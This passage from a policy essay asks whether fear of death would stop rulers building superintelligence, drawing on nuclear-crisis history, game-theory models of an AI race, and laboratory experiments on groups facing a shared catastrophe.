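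Mao was speaking without a script, and the archives also hold a version of the speech that he edited. Even in the unedited text, he called the prospect "very scary", asked for fifteen years of peace and spoke of a war that the imperialists would impose. Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, in their hostile biography *Mao* (2005), treat such talk as evidence of real indifference to mass death. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai describe a leader who told his people not to fear American nuclear weapons but took the threat seriously enough to order the development of China's own in January 1955.

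Both accounts may be partly right, because Mao's policies at home did kill tens of millions of people. But his reasoning in Moscow depended on half of humanity surviving, and a believer in world communism would not want a world without people. His remark to the Finnish ambassador in January 1955 is harder to explain away. He said that even if American bombs blew up the whole Earth, it would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system.

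Mao's conduct suggests he was more frightened than he admitted. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island, which was reckless against a nuclear superpower. When Moscow hinted at a nuclear attack later that year, Mao agreed to talks. He left Beijing for Wuhan that October, and other leaders scattered to different cities in case of a strike.

### Castro's letter

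Fidel Castro came closer to recommending nuclear war in earnest. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely by air strikes (*Fidel Castro's Letter*). If the Americans instead invaded to occupy the island, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let the United States strike first with nuclear weapons, and "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

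People have argued about this sentence since the letter became public in 1990. The Los Angeles Times headlined its story *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in '62*. The Deseret News, in *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990), reported that the letter appeared to show the opposite, because Castro wanted a nuclear response only to an invasion. The ambiguity was partly deliberate. The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, later recalled that when he asked Castro whether he meant that Moscow should strike first, Castro said he did not want to put it so directly.

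Castro was proposing a nuclear attack in response to an invasion of Cuba. Since the invasion would have been by conventional forces, the Soviet Union would have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Khrushchev understood Castro to be proposing a first strike. He had already written, in his *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro* (1962), that President Kennedy's promise not to invade would protect Cuba, and on 30 October he told Castro that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war. Castro replied the next day that he had not asked the Soviet Union to be the aggressor.

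During the 1962 missile crisis, Castro "could not conceive of any retreat", according to an account reproduced on the blog dwkcommentaries, which draws on a book about a 1992 conference in Havana. At that conference he said he had taken it for granted that an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that Cuba would disappear. He was 36 at the time of the crisis and, as far as anyone knows, had no wish to die, but he expected an invasion to destroy him and his revolution anyway and wanted the enemy destroyed too. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he knew now, it had not been worth it.

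Castro's letter shows the risk of relying on self-preservation in a crisis, when a ruler may conclude that he cannot be saved. Castro had no authority to launch the missiles, and Khrushchev, who did, still had a great deal to lose. North Korea's leadership has nuclear weapons and a policy similar to what Castro proposed. A law of September 2022 calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. Kim is therefore deterred while he feels safe, but he might not be if he expected to die.

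### Why nuclear deterrence is a limited guide

Defenders of the self-preservation argument can answer that Mao backed down in the end, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles and the Kims have never fired theirs. Whatever these men said, they avoided an act that would probably have killed them. If superintelligence is just as deadly, rulers like them would avoid building it too.

For a ruler who is nearly certain that superintelligence would be disastrous for him, building it is comparable to firing a nuclear missile at a nuclear power. But experts still disagree about superintelligence, whereas no serious adviser would deny that a ruler who fires the missile can expect missiles back within the hour.

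A nuclear first strike also offers an autocratic ruler very little. The enemy could still destroy him, and even a successful attack might leave his country in ruins. A ruler who builds superintelligence hopes for wealth, military dominance and perhaps permanent safety from his own generals. He might accept a 10 percent risk of death for those rewards but refuse the same risk to destroy an enemy's capital.

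Firing a missile is a single, unmistakable decision, but a ruler would approach superintelligence through a long series of training runs, most of which would do no harm and produce something useful. After each harmless run, his engineers could truthfully report that the last warning had not come true, so he might never knowingly choose to risk his life.

In one respect, though, superintelligence should frighten an autocratic ruler more than nuclear weapons do. Nuclear deterrence depends on his enemy's willingness to retaliate, and he can hope that an American president would hesitate. He would have no such hope if he really believed that superintelligence would kill everyone. He would have more reason to hold back from building it than any nuclear-armed ruler has had to hold back from attacking, unless he also believed that someone else was about to build it.

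## When joining pays for a state that believes in the danger

A government that fears superintelligence still has to guess what its rivals will do. Game theory is the study of such choices, where the best decision depends on what others decide. Researchers have applied it to the AI race and reached opposite conclusions about whether a moratorium could last.

### Two games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the payoffs below to describe the AI race as advocates of racing see it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the best humans at every mental task. Several of these models concern AGI, but the reasoning carries over to superintelligence.) Higher numbers are better, and only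 their order determines which game it is.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back is worthless here unless someone enforces it, because each side would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

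In a *trust game*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and defects only from fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the AI race really looks like this:

| Trust game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. Both holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

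With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe a trust game, but they value mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2 and a mutual race at 1. With their numbers, A should hold back if it thinks the chance is more than one in nine. They conclude that a treaty could work even with far from perfect verification, because states have so much to lose from a race. This conclusion follows from their payoffs, but those are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

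### Which game the AI race is

People who favour racing usually assume a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a state that broke out could gain a decisive lead in months. The commentator Hunter Ash argued this year that the precedent of nuclear deterrence is not reassuring, because the victim of a secret superintelligence project could not retaliate. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

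In the 2026 essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher replies to both men. Suppose the rival is holding back, and extinction would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. A state that builds alone with a 10 percent risk of extinction has a 90 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 9, so on average it gains nothing. At any higher risk it does better to hold back, which makes the game a trust game. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is correct only if extinction is exactly as bad as winning is good.

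This calculation does not depend on how bad it would be to *lose* the race, because a state whose rival is holding back is in no danger of losing. Fear of losing explains why a state races against a rival that is racing, but a state would break an agreement its rival was keeping only if it wanted to win.

Katzke and Futerman reach the trust game by accepting the racers' own premise that superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power. If so, a rival that sees it coming has reason to attack first, and a state that loses control of it faces something that powerful. Even a state that kept control would have given a few people enough power to overthrow its constitution. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that the power that makes the race worth winning also makes it too dangerous to run, and that each state should prefer that nobody runs it.

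But they also give an example in which a state that cares only about survival builds superintelligence anyway. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading to either lost control or Chinese domination, which it regards as equally bad. It builds because the 10 percent risk is smaller. A better understanding of the danger would help only if it raised the first number above the second, or also convinced China and so lowered the second.

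Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make three changes to the first table to produce the second. A mutual race is worse than its advocates admit, so they lower its value from 2 to 1. Winning alone may not bring domination, so they lower that from 4 to 3. Cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research, so they raise mutual restraint from 3 to 5. The first change alone does nothing to stop cheating, because if the other state holds back, a state still gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back too. A government therefore has to believe that successful cheating would be a bad result for itself, since fear of the race in general is not enough.

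Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, do not take a side. In their model two equal countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. Being first is worth *F* and being second *S*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost *k*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

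(0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) > *k*,

and a trust game when the inequality runs the other way. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, namely its extra chance of being first multiplied by how much better first is than second.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 20 percent chance of beating a reckless one. If two equally matched countries are both cautious, one that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, a gain worth 0.3 × 80, or 24. If acceleration carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the loss from a catastrophe must exceed 240, three times the difference between coming first and second, before restraint can hold. Extinction would easily exceed that threshold, but an accident that wrecks part of the internet may not.

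Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, earning something from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives. They emphasise that restraint is easier when the cautious pace earns more in the meantime, but it seems more realistic that racing would earn more, which makes restraint harder. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, an average of nine years pass before the year it arrives. A country that would earn 2 more a year by racing alone than under mutual restraint gains another 18 over that time, so by the same formula the expected cost of acceleration has to exceed 42 instead of 24. A government may agree that the race ends in deadly danger and still be unwilling to give up the profits it would earn before then. Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other, because a country whose cheating sets off a permanent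 race loses the benefits of all the years of cooperation that would have followed.

Most later authors start from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much caution to sacrifice for speed. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know where they stand in the race. A team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly how much caution it has to give up to get ahead. The teams can choose to be careful but cannot agree to stop, so the model is more useful for understanding why a race is dangerous than for judging whether states can avoid one.

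### A frontrunner and a laggard

None of these models offers much insight into a hold-out state such as Russia, which is well behind in AI development. Roussel and colleagues do distinguish a frontrunner from a laggard, in a model whose results depend on five quantities, and they conclude that a moratorium can be in both states' interest.

- **The capability gap, Δ**, is the frontrunner's lead. It is zero when the two are level.
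- **Uncertainty, σ**, is how much luck matters. When it is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
- **The safety level, s**, is the chance that a state's superintelligence, if it gets one, stays under control. A state that pauses has *s* = 1. A state that races has *s* = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.
- **The winner's advantage, W**, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
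- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C**, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*.

If both states pause, or both race, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P*<sub>win</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>).

With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 gives a state a 95 percent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses takes no precautions, which multiplies its odds of winning by e<sup>*B*</sup>, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. With the numbers above, *B* is 1.5, so the odds are multiplied by about 4.5.

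Now take a laggard whose rival is pausing. Call its chance of winning *p* if it pauses too, and *q* if it races. Pausing is worth

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*),

and racing is worth

*q*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *W*).

Setting the value of pausing at least as high as that of racing, and solving for *C*, gives

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] · (1 − *p*/*q*) − 1.

The boost formula implies that 1 − *p*/*q* equals (1 − *p*)(1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>), and 1 − *p* is simply the frontrunner's chance of winning. So the laggard pauses when

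***C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] · (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) · *P*<sub>win</sub> − 1.**

With *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6 when the two states are level and 3.9 when the frontrunner leads by 0.3. It never exceeds 4.2, however far behind the laggard falls. Since defeat is worth 0 when *W* is 1, a threshold of 3.9 means that catastrophe has to be worse than defeat by almost four times as much as victory is better than it.

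### Why poor odds do not remove the temptation

A state with little hope of winning needs more persuading to stop than one in a close race. Its project can cause a catastrophe only if it succeeds, so poor odds reduce the danger of trying as well as the reward, as in the earlier example of the threatened ruler.

| | Level with its rival | Far behind (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if it pauses | 50% | 4.7% |
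| Chance of winning if it races | 81.8% | 18.2% |
| Chance of winning *safely* if it races | 69.5% | 15.5% |
| Chance of a safe win gained by racing | 19.5 points | 10.8 points |
| Chance that its project ends in catastrophe | 12.3% | 2.7% |
| Gain divided by risk (the threshold for *C*) | 1.6 | 3.9 |

A state far behind its rival gains less by racing than a state that is level, but the difference in what they risk is even larger. The level state already had an even chance of a perfectly safe victory, which racing endangers, while the state far behind had almost no such chance to lose.

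By contrast, a frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 pauses whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races, a frontrunner that pauses still has an 82 percent chance of winning, and its win is always safe. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 95 percent, but 15 percent of those wins would be disasters, so its chance of a safe win would be slightly lower, at 81 percent.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In *Preemption* both states race. In *Trust* they can settle into either a mutual pause or a mutual race, as in the trust game. In *Subversion* the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In *Safe Harmony* both pause. Which world the two states are in depends on the lead and on *C*:

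| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73% chance of winning) | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.3 (95% chance of winning) | – | – | below 3.9 | above 3.9 |

Trust matters only when the two states are close. Once the lead exceeds about 0.13, better communication or friendlier relations would not change the outcome, because the laggard races out of expected gain rather than fear. It stops only if it comes to see catastrophe as bad enough or likely enough. So Subversion, rather than the trust game, best fits the sceptics' worry about rogue states.

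### What a stronger belief in the danger does

Yudkowsky and Soares want a ruler to believe that racing means almost certain death. Varying the 15 percent in the model shows what that belief would do. For a very distant laggard, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold falls from about 6.9 to 0.05 as the laggard's estimate of the risk from racing rises from 5 to 95 percent.

| Believed risk of racing | Threshold for *C* | Racing multiplies the odds of winning by | Threshold if the boost stays at 4.5 |
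|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 1.6 | 14.5 |
| 15% | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 148 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 0.05 | about 13,000 | None (it always pauses) |

The middle columns need to be read together because the model uses the same number, 1 − *s*, for both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by cutting corners. This is reasonable for small changes, since caution takes time. But if a ruler reads a frightening report and raises his estimate of the danger from 15 to 95 percent, the model improves his chances three-thousandfold, even though his engineers are no faster than before.

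The last column holds the boost at its original size, which removes this side effect and makes belief matter even more. At a 5 percent risk, the distant laggard races unless the gap between defeat and catastrophe is more than 14 times the gap between victory and defeat. Above a risk of about 78 percent, it pauses even if it regards extinction as no worse than defeat, because racing would lower its chance of winning safely.

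That last point matters for a ruler who expects a victorious enemy to kill him. For him, extinction and defeat are about equally bad, so his *C* is near zero. In the original model he would race even at a 95 percent risk, since a 5 percent chance of living is better than almost none. If the boost is held fixed, he would stop. So whether the most desperate rulers can be persuaded depends partly on how much time a reckless project saves, which nobody knows.

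If the risk of extinction is 95 percent, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, hardly any realistic prize would tempt other rulers. If it is 5 to 15 percent, their decision still depends on how they weigh extinction against defeat.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving in the right direction. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite the open letters of 2023, the summit at Bletchley Park, the founding of AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies. It also shows people becoming more worried in general, which could mean they think catastrophe is more likely, would be worse, or both. It reveals very little about what a laggard believes, though in most of their model the laggard's belief determines whether both sides pause.

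### What "pausing" means in the model

In this model, a state that pauses keeps building superintelligence with full safety and may still win. When both states pause and the frontrunner leads by 0.3, the frontrunner gets superintelligence 95 percent of the time. If the winner takes everything, a laggard that agrees to pause accepts very likely defeat in exchange for safety.

The state is understandably tempted to cheat, because the arrangement resembles a moratorium that lasts until the science is ready and then lets the leader build superintelligence first. A Russian or Chinese official might well suspect that Americans have this in mind. It differs from an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence for decades and everyone keeps roughly their current position.

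Suppose the laggard values its present independence at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory, and a real moratorium would preserve it. A project that succeeds is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and one that fails leaves the laggard where it was. The laggard then pauses when *C* is above about 2.3, compared with 3.9 in the original model. A laggard that is content with the status quo is much easier to persuade to pause, while one that already regards its position as hopeless (a value near 0) is harder, with a threshold of 5.7.

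The frontrunner gives up much more under a real moratorium. In the original model, it pauses willingly because it loses nothing by pausing. Under a true halt, it has to exchange a 95 percent chance of safe victory for the status quo. If it believes that it can build superintelligence safely by being careful, it will not agree to halt at any value of *C*, because it does not expect a catastrophe. To agree, it has to believe that *no* available method is safe, however slowly it goes. Scientists who say only that racing is dangerous would give the frontrunner a reason to continue carefully rather than stop.

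Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of tamper-resistant chips that could prove how their owners use them, include a small model that is closer to a real halt. Keeping the agreement preserves the current balance of power and is worth 1. If one state cheats, the other finds out and the agreement collapses into a race. Winning that race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. The agreement is stable if

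*U* × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance that the cheat wins) < 1.

They suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. At 10 percent, a state keeps the agreement unless it thinks its chance of winning is better than 74 percent. If the chance of catastrophe is above one in three, the state keeps the agreement however likely it is to win.

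In this model, a laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning gets only 0.27 from cheating, compared with 1 from complying. Winning would have to be worth more than five times the status quo to tempt it. Poor odds therefore deter a laggard from cheating, which is the opposite of what Roussel and colleagues find. The results differ because the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model was going to lose anyway, so it loses nothing more by failing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, it had something to lose, and its cheating sets off a race that it is unlikely to win.

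A weak state therefore has good reason to comply with a halt that protects its position as a laggard, if its rivals would abandon the halt on catching it cheating. The rivals must be able to detect cheating and be ready to restart, and neither is simple. A state that cheats undetected until it is close to success is back in the position that Roussel and colleagues describe.

The frontrunner is again harder to persuade. With an 80 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, it gets 1.08 from racing and stays out. If it puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, racing is worth only 0.96 and it joins. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement more attractive to the frontrunner. They also acknowledge that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by machines. If states do prefer defeat to extinction,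 racing is somewhat more attractive than the inequality implies, especially when the risk is low.

The model of Roussel and colleagues also leaves out the chance that nobody succeeds. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula somebody always builds it, and σ only makes the winner harder to predict. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a laggard 0.3 behind from 3.9 to 1.9, because cutting corners no longer improves its odds of winning by much. They read this as evidence that doubt about the technology encourages restraint, but a safer conclusion is that states are less inclined to race when racing does little to help them win.

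### Unequal beliefs

In these models, all the states know the same things and fear them equally. Roussel and colleagues assume a single value of *C* that both players accept, and Abraham and colleagues make the same kind of assumption. Both papers list differing beliefs as a question for later research. The self-preservation argument is hard to assess without answering that question, because it concerns a state that might not share everyone else's fear.

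Extra conviction in Washington does not make up for a lack of it elsewhere, because each state acts on its own belief. Suppose that a frontrunner far ahead of its rival thinks racing is 95 percent likely to end in catastrophe, while the laggard thinks it is 5 percent likely to. Both put *C* at 3. The laggard's threshold is then 6.9, so it races. If both states held their average belief of 50 percent, the laggard's threshold would be about 1 and it would pause.

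Each state must also judge what the other believes. A state that fears AI but thinks its rival is reckless will expect the rival to race, and in a trust game that expectation is enough to make it race too. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which of them is ahead. In the examples above, the frontrunner and the laggard face very different incentives, so two states that each believed they were far behind might both race.

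A state that expects a race can also help bring it about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that starts to race convinces its rival that racing is necessary. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, thought China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If that is still true, American leaders who treat a Chinese race to superintelligence as inevitable may be helping to cause it.

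### Many states

Restraint becomes more fragile as the number of capable states grows, even if each of them is fairly trustworthy. In an extension of Katzke and Futerman's example, a state that sees a 10 percent risk in building holds back if it has one rival and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the rival will cheat. If it has five rivals, each with the same 5 percent chance of cheating and each deciding independently, the chance that at least one cheats is about 23 percent, and by the same reasoning the state builds.

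A halt also fails if the least worried capable state decides to go ahead. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges it independently, the one who acts is usually the one who most overestimates its merits.

Imagine that the true risk of catastrophe is 50 percent and that each government makes an honest estimate, which is typically off by 20 percentage points or so in one direction or the other. (In technical terms, the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points.)

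| Number of capable states | Average of the lowest estimate | Same, if typical errors are 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 47% |
| 5 | 27% | 44% |
| 10 | 19% | 42% |

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind and puts *C* at 2 stops racing when it believes the risk is above about 32 percent. By that standard, two capable states would usually both hold back, but in a group of five at least one would usually race, even though no state is reckless and the average opinion of the risk is the same in both groups.

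The right-hand column suggests that a scientific consensus could help by bringing governments' estimates of the danger closer together, even if it didn't raise the average. Even ten states would then usually all stay above 32 percent. A panel with members from many countries is well suited to this, if the governments most inclined to doubt its findings listen to it. More campaigning in countries that are already worried would raise the average but not the lowest estimate.

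Limits on chips are therefore useful even to people who expect persuasion to work, because the limits reduce the number of rulers who need persuading.

### How much the winner would gain

The results above with *W* = 1 assume that the first state to control superintelligence takes everything. A state that could tolerate losing has little reason to gamble. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the threshold for a laggard that is 0.3 behind falls from 3.9 to about 2.5 if *W* is 0.7 and to 1.5 if *W* is 0.5. If *W* is 0.2, the laggard pauses even if catastrophe is no worse than total defeat.

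Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to start improving one another so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes impossible to close, after which those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but say it requires the gain in military power to come as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one or attack before it was complete. It also requires superintelligence to be able to defeat a nuclear deterrent.

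In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon doubts that AI could let a state escape nuclear retaliation. The state would have to destroy all its enemy's weapons at once or stop them all from arriving. To destroy them, it would need to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work perfectly in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could use decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could also choose between plans by tossing coins in a private room, since no machine, however intelligent, can predict a coin toss without information that it has no way of getting.

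He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder. An enemy whose missiles are blocked can still smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or release them from underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, seemingly in part because it fears American missile defences.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the United States vastly richer, the country would still risk losing cities if it tried to remove Kim Jong Un.

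Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state whose AI is many generations ahead might dominate its rivals, but a state only one generation ahead might not. Rivals can also stay close by stealing the leading model. They also argue that the explosive progress Aschenbrenner expects would make superintelligence harder to control, and a state that loses control of its superintelligence gains nothing from having built it first.

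These arguments are strong on invasion but weaker on other kinds of loss. Fearon expects AI to improve propaganda and to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, and a regime may fear subversion more than invasion. He also concedes he has no answer to a machine that could control the minds of a country's leaders. A loser that kept its independence might still end up much poorer and less influential than the winner. A *W* well below 1 seems more likely than Aschenbrenner allows, at least between nuclear powers, but *W* is probably not close to zero.

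The dispute affects some hold-outs more than others. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons protect Russia, China and North Korea whoever wins the race to superintelligence. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so it has more reason than they do to fear a rival's superintelligence, and therefore to want its own, though it is much less able to build one.

A ruler can believe both Fearon's claim that superintelligence cannot defeat North Korea's deterrent and Yudkowsky's claim that it could kill everyone, because the two tasks are different. A government that uses superintelligence to conquer a rival wants its own cities to survive, so it has to prevent every act of retaliation. Retaliation would not deter a machine that had escaped control and was indifferent to which cities were destroyed, and a nuclear war might even serve its goals. A ruler who holds both beliefs has very strong reasons to join a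 moratorium, since he expects superintelligence to gain him little and thinks it could kill him. But this combination of beliefs is hard to maintain, because anyone who persuades him that AI is too weak to threaten his missiles may also persuade him that it is not a danger to his life.

Rulers' beliefs about the prize matter as much as the truth about it. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, whatever it can really do. A mistaken belief that a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation could provoke an attack, or keep a state out of a moratorium that would have served its interests. When Donald Trump says that whoever wins with AI wins, he implies to every other government that *W* equals 1.

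## Experiments on groups that face a shared catastrophe

Nobody can measure what governments would gain or lose by racing to superintelligence, but economists can observe what people do when a shared disaster threatens their own money. In a series of laboratory games, each player is asked to give something up, and the whole group suffers if too few do. The researchers mostly had climate change in mind. For AI, the question is how much players must know about the danger before self-interest leads them to make that sacrifice.

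### When fear can hold a treaty together

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), the economist Scott Barrett asked whether fear of a catastrophe could enforce a treaty by itself. In his model, countries make costly efforts to avoid the catastrophe, and if their total effort falls short of a threshold, each suffers the same large loss.

In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries need 600 units of effort between them, or 30 each. Thirty units cost a country 450, and it gets back 1 for every unit that any country contributes. If the other 19 do their share, the last country would save about 420 on balance by shirking, but it would bring on the catastrophe. It therefore does its share if the catastrophe would cost it more than that, and nobody has to punish it. It is also stable for every country to do very little, because none can reach 600 alone. The countries need a treaty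 only to settle on the better outcome, a task for which Barrett considers treaties "exquisitely suited".

If the threshold could be anywhere between 550 and 650, with every value equally likely, each country has to contribute 32.5 units to be sure of avoiding catastrophe. A country that contributes one unit less saves 31.5 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, so each country will contribute less unless the catastrophe would cost it more than 3,150. Barrett's own figure is higher, at 9,923. If the countries could act as one, however, the full effort would be worthwhile for a catastrophe that cost each of them as little as 78.

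Uncertainty about how *bad* the catastrophe would be makes no difference in this model, as long as the average loss stays the same. Barrett's example is the millennium bug. Everyone knew exactly when computers might fail, but not how much damage would follow.

Barrett assumes that the loss is finite. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that some climate risks could justify almost unlimited effort, and Barrett points out that on Weitzman's assumptions every country would do all it could, whatever the others did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar of a ruler who understands superintelligence. But Barrett cites Kenneth Arrow's objection that assumptions like Weitzman's put an infinite value on a human life, whereas people accept small risks of death every day.

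### How likely the disaster has to be

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability they knew in advance.

When that probability was 90 percent, five of the ten groups reached the target. At 50 percent one group in ten did, and at 10 percent none did.

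The players' incentives explain most of these results. A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep on average €4 when the risk was 90 percent, €20 when it was 50 percent and €36 when it was 10 percent. The groups therefore had no good reason to reach the target when the risk was 10 percent, which is about where many experts put the risk of extinction from AI. A ruler values his life far more than a student values €40, but a moratorium would also require him to give up something worth far more than €20.

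Barrett thinks that half the groups facing a 90 percent risk failed mainly because the players could not communicate. He calculates that a treaty would have held without outside enforcement. If one of the six players dropped out, the other five would do best to cut their contributions to €84 in total. The dropout would then have to pay the missing €36 or take a 90 percent risk of losing everything. Either way, the dropout could expect to end up with €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty.

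The members of an AI treaty could not use this threat against a hold-out state. It works in the game because one player's money can replace another's, but no amount of caution by other states can make up for one that builds superintelligence.

### Knowing the loss and knowing the line

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

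In the basic version, the threshold was 150 chips. In the other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg then tried narrower ranges for the threshold in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
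|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, while uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation. (The 2014 results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, so they are not a replication.)

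The players who faced the widest range proposed a total of 166 chips on average, compared with 152 in groups that knew the threshold, and they pledged slightly more. They then contributed about half as much as those groups, 77 chips compared with 151. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to get other people to contribute. Governments could likewise call for strict limits on AI without intending to observe them.

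Ten groups, with 100 players in total, knew both the threshold and the loss. Two of these groups failed because one player in each gave far less than they had pledged. This may be the experiment's most important result for the question of rogue states, because a single person could defeat a group even when conditions for cooperation were close to ideal.

### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

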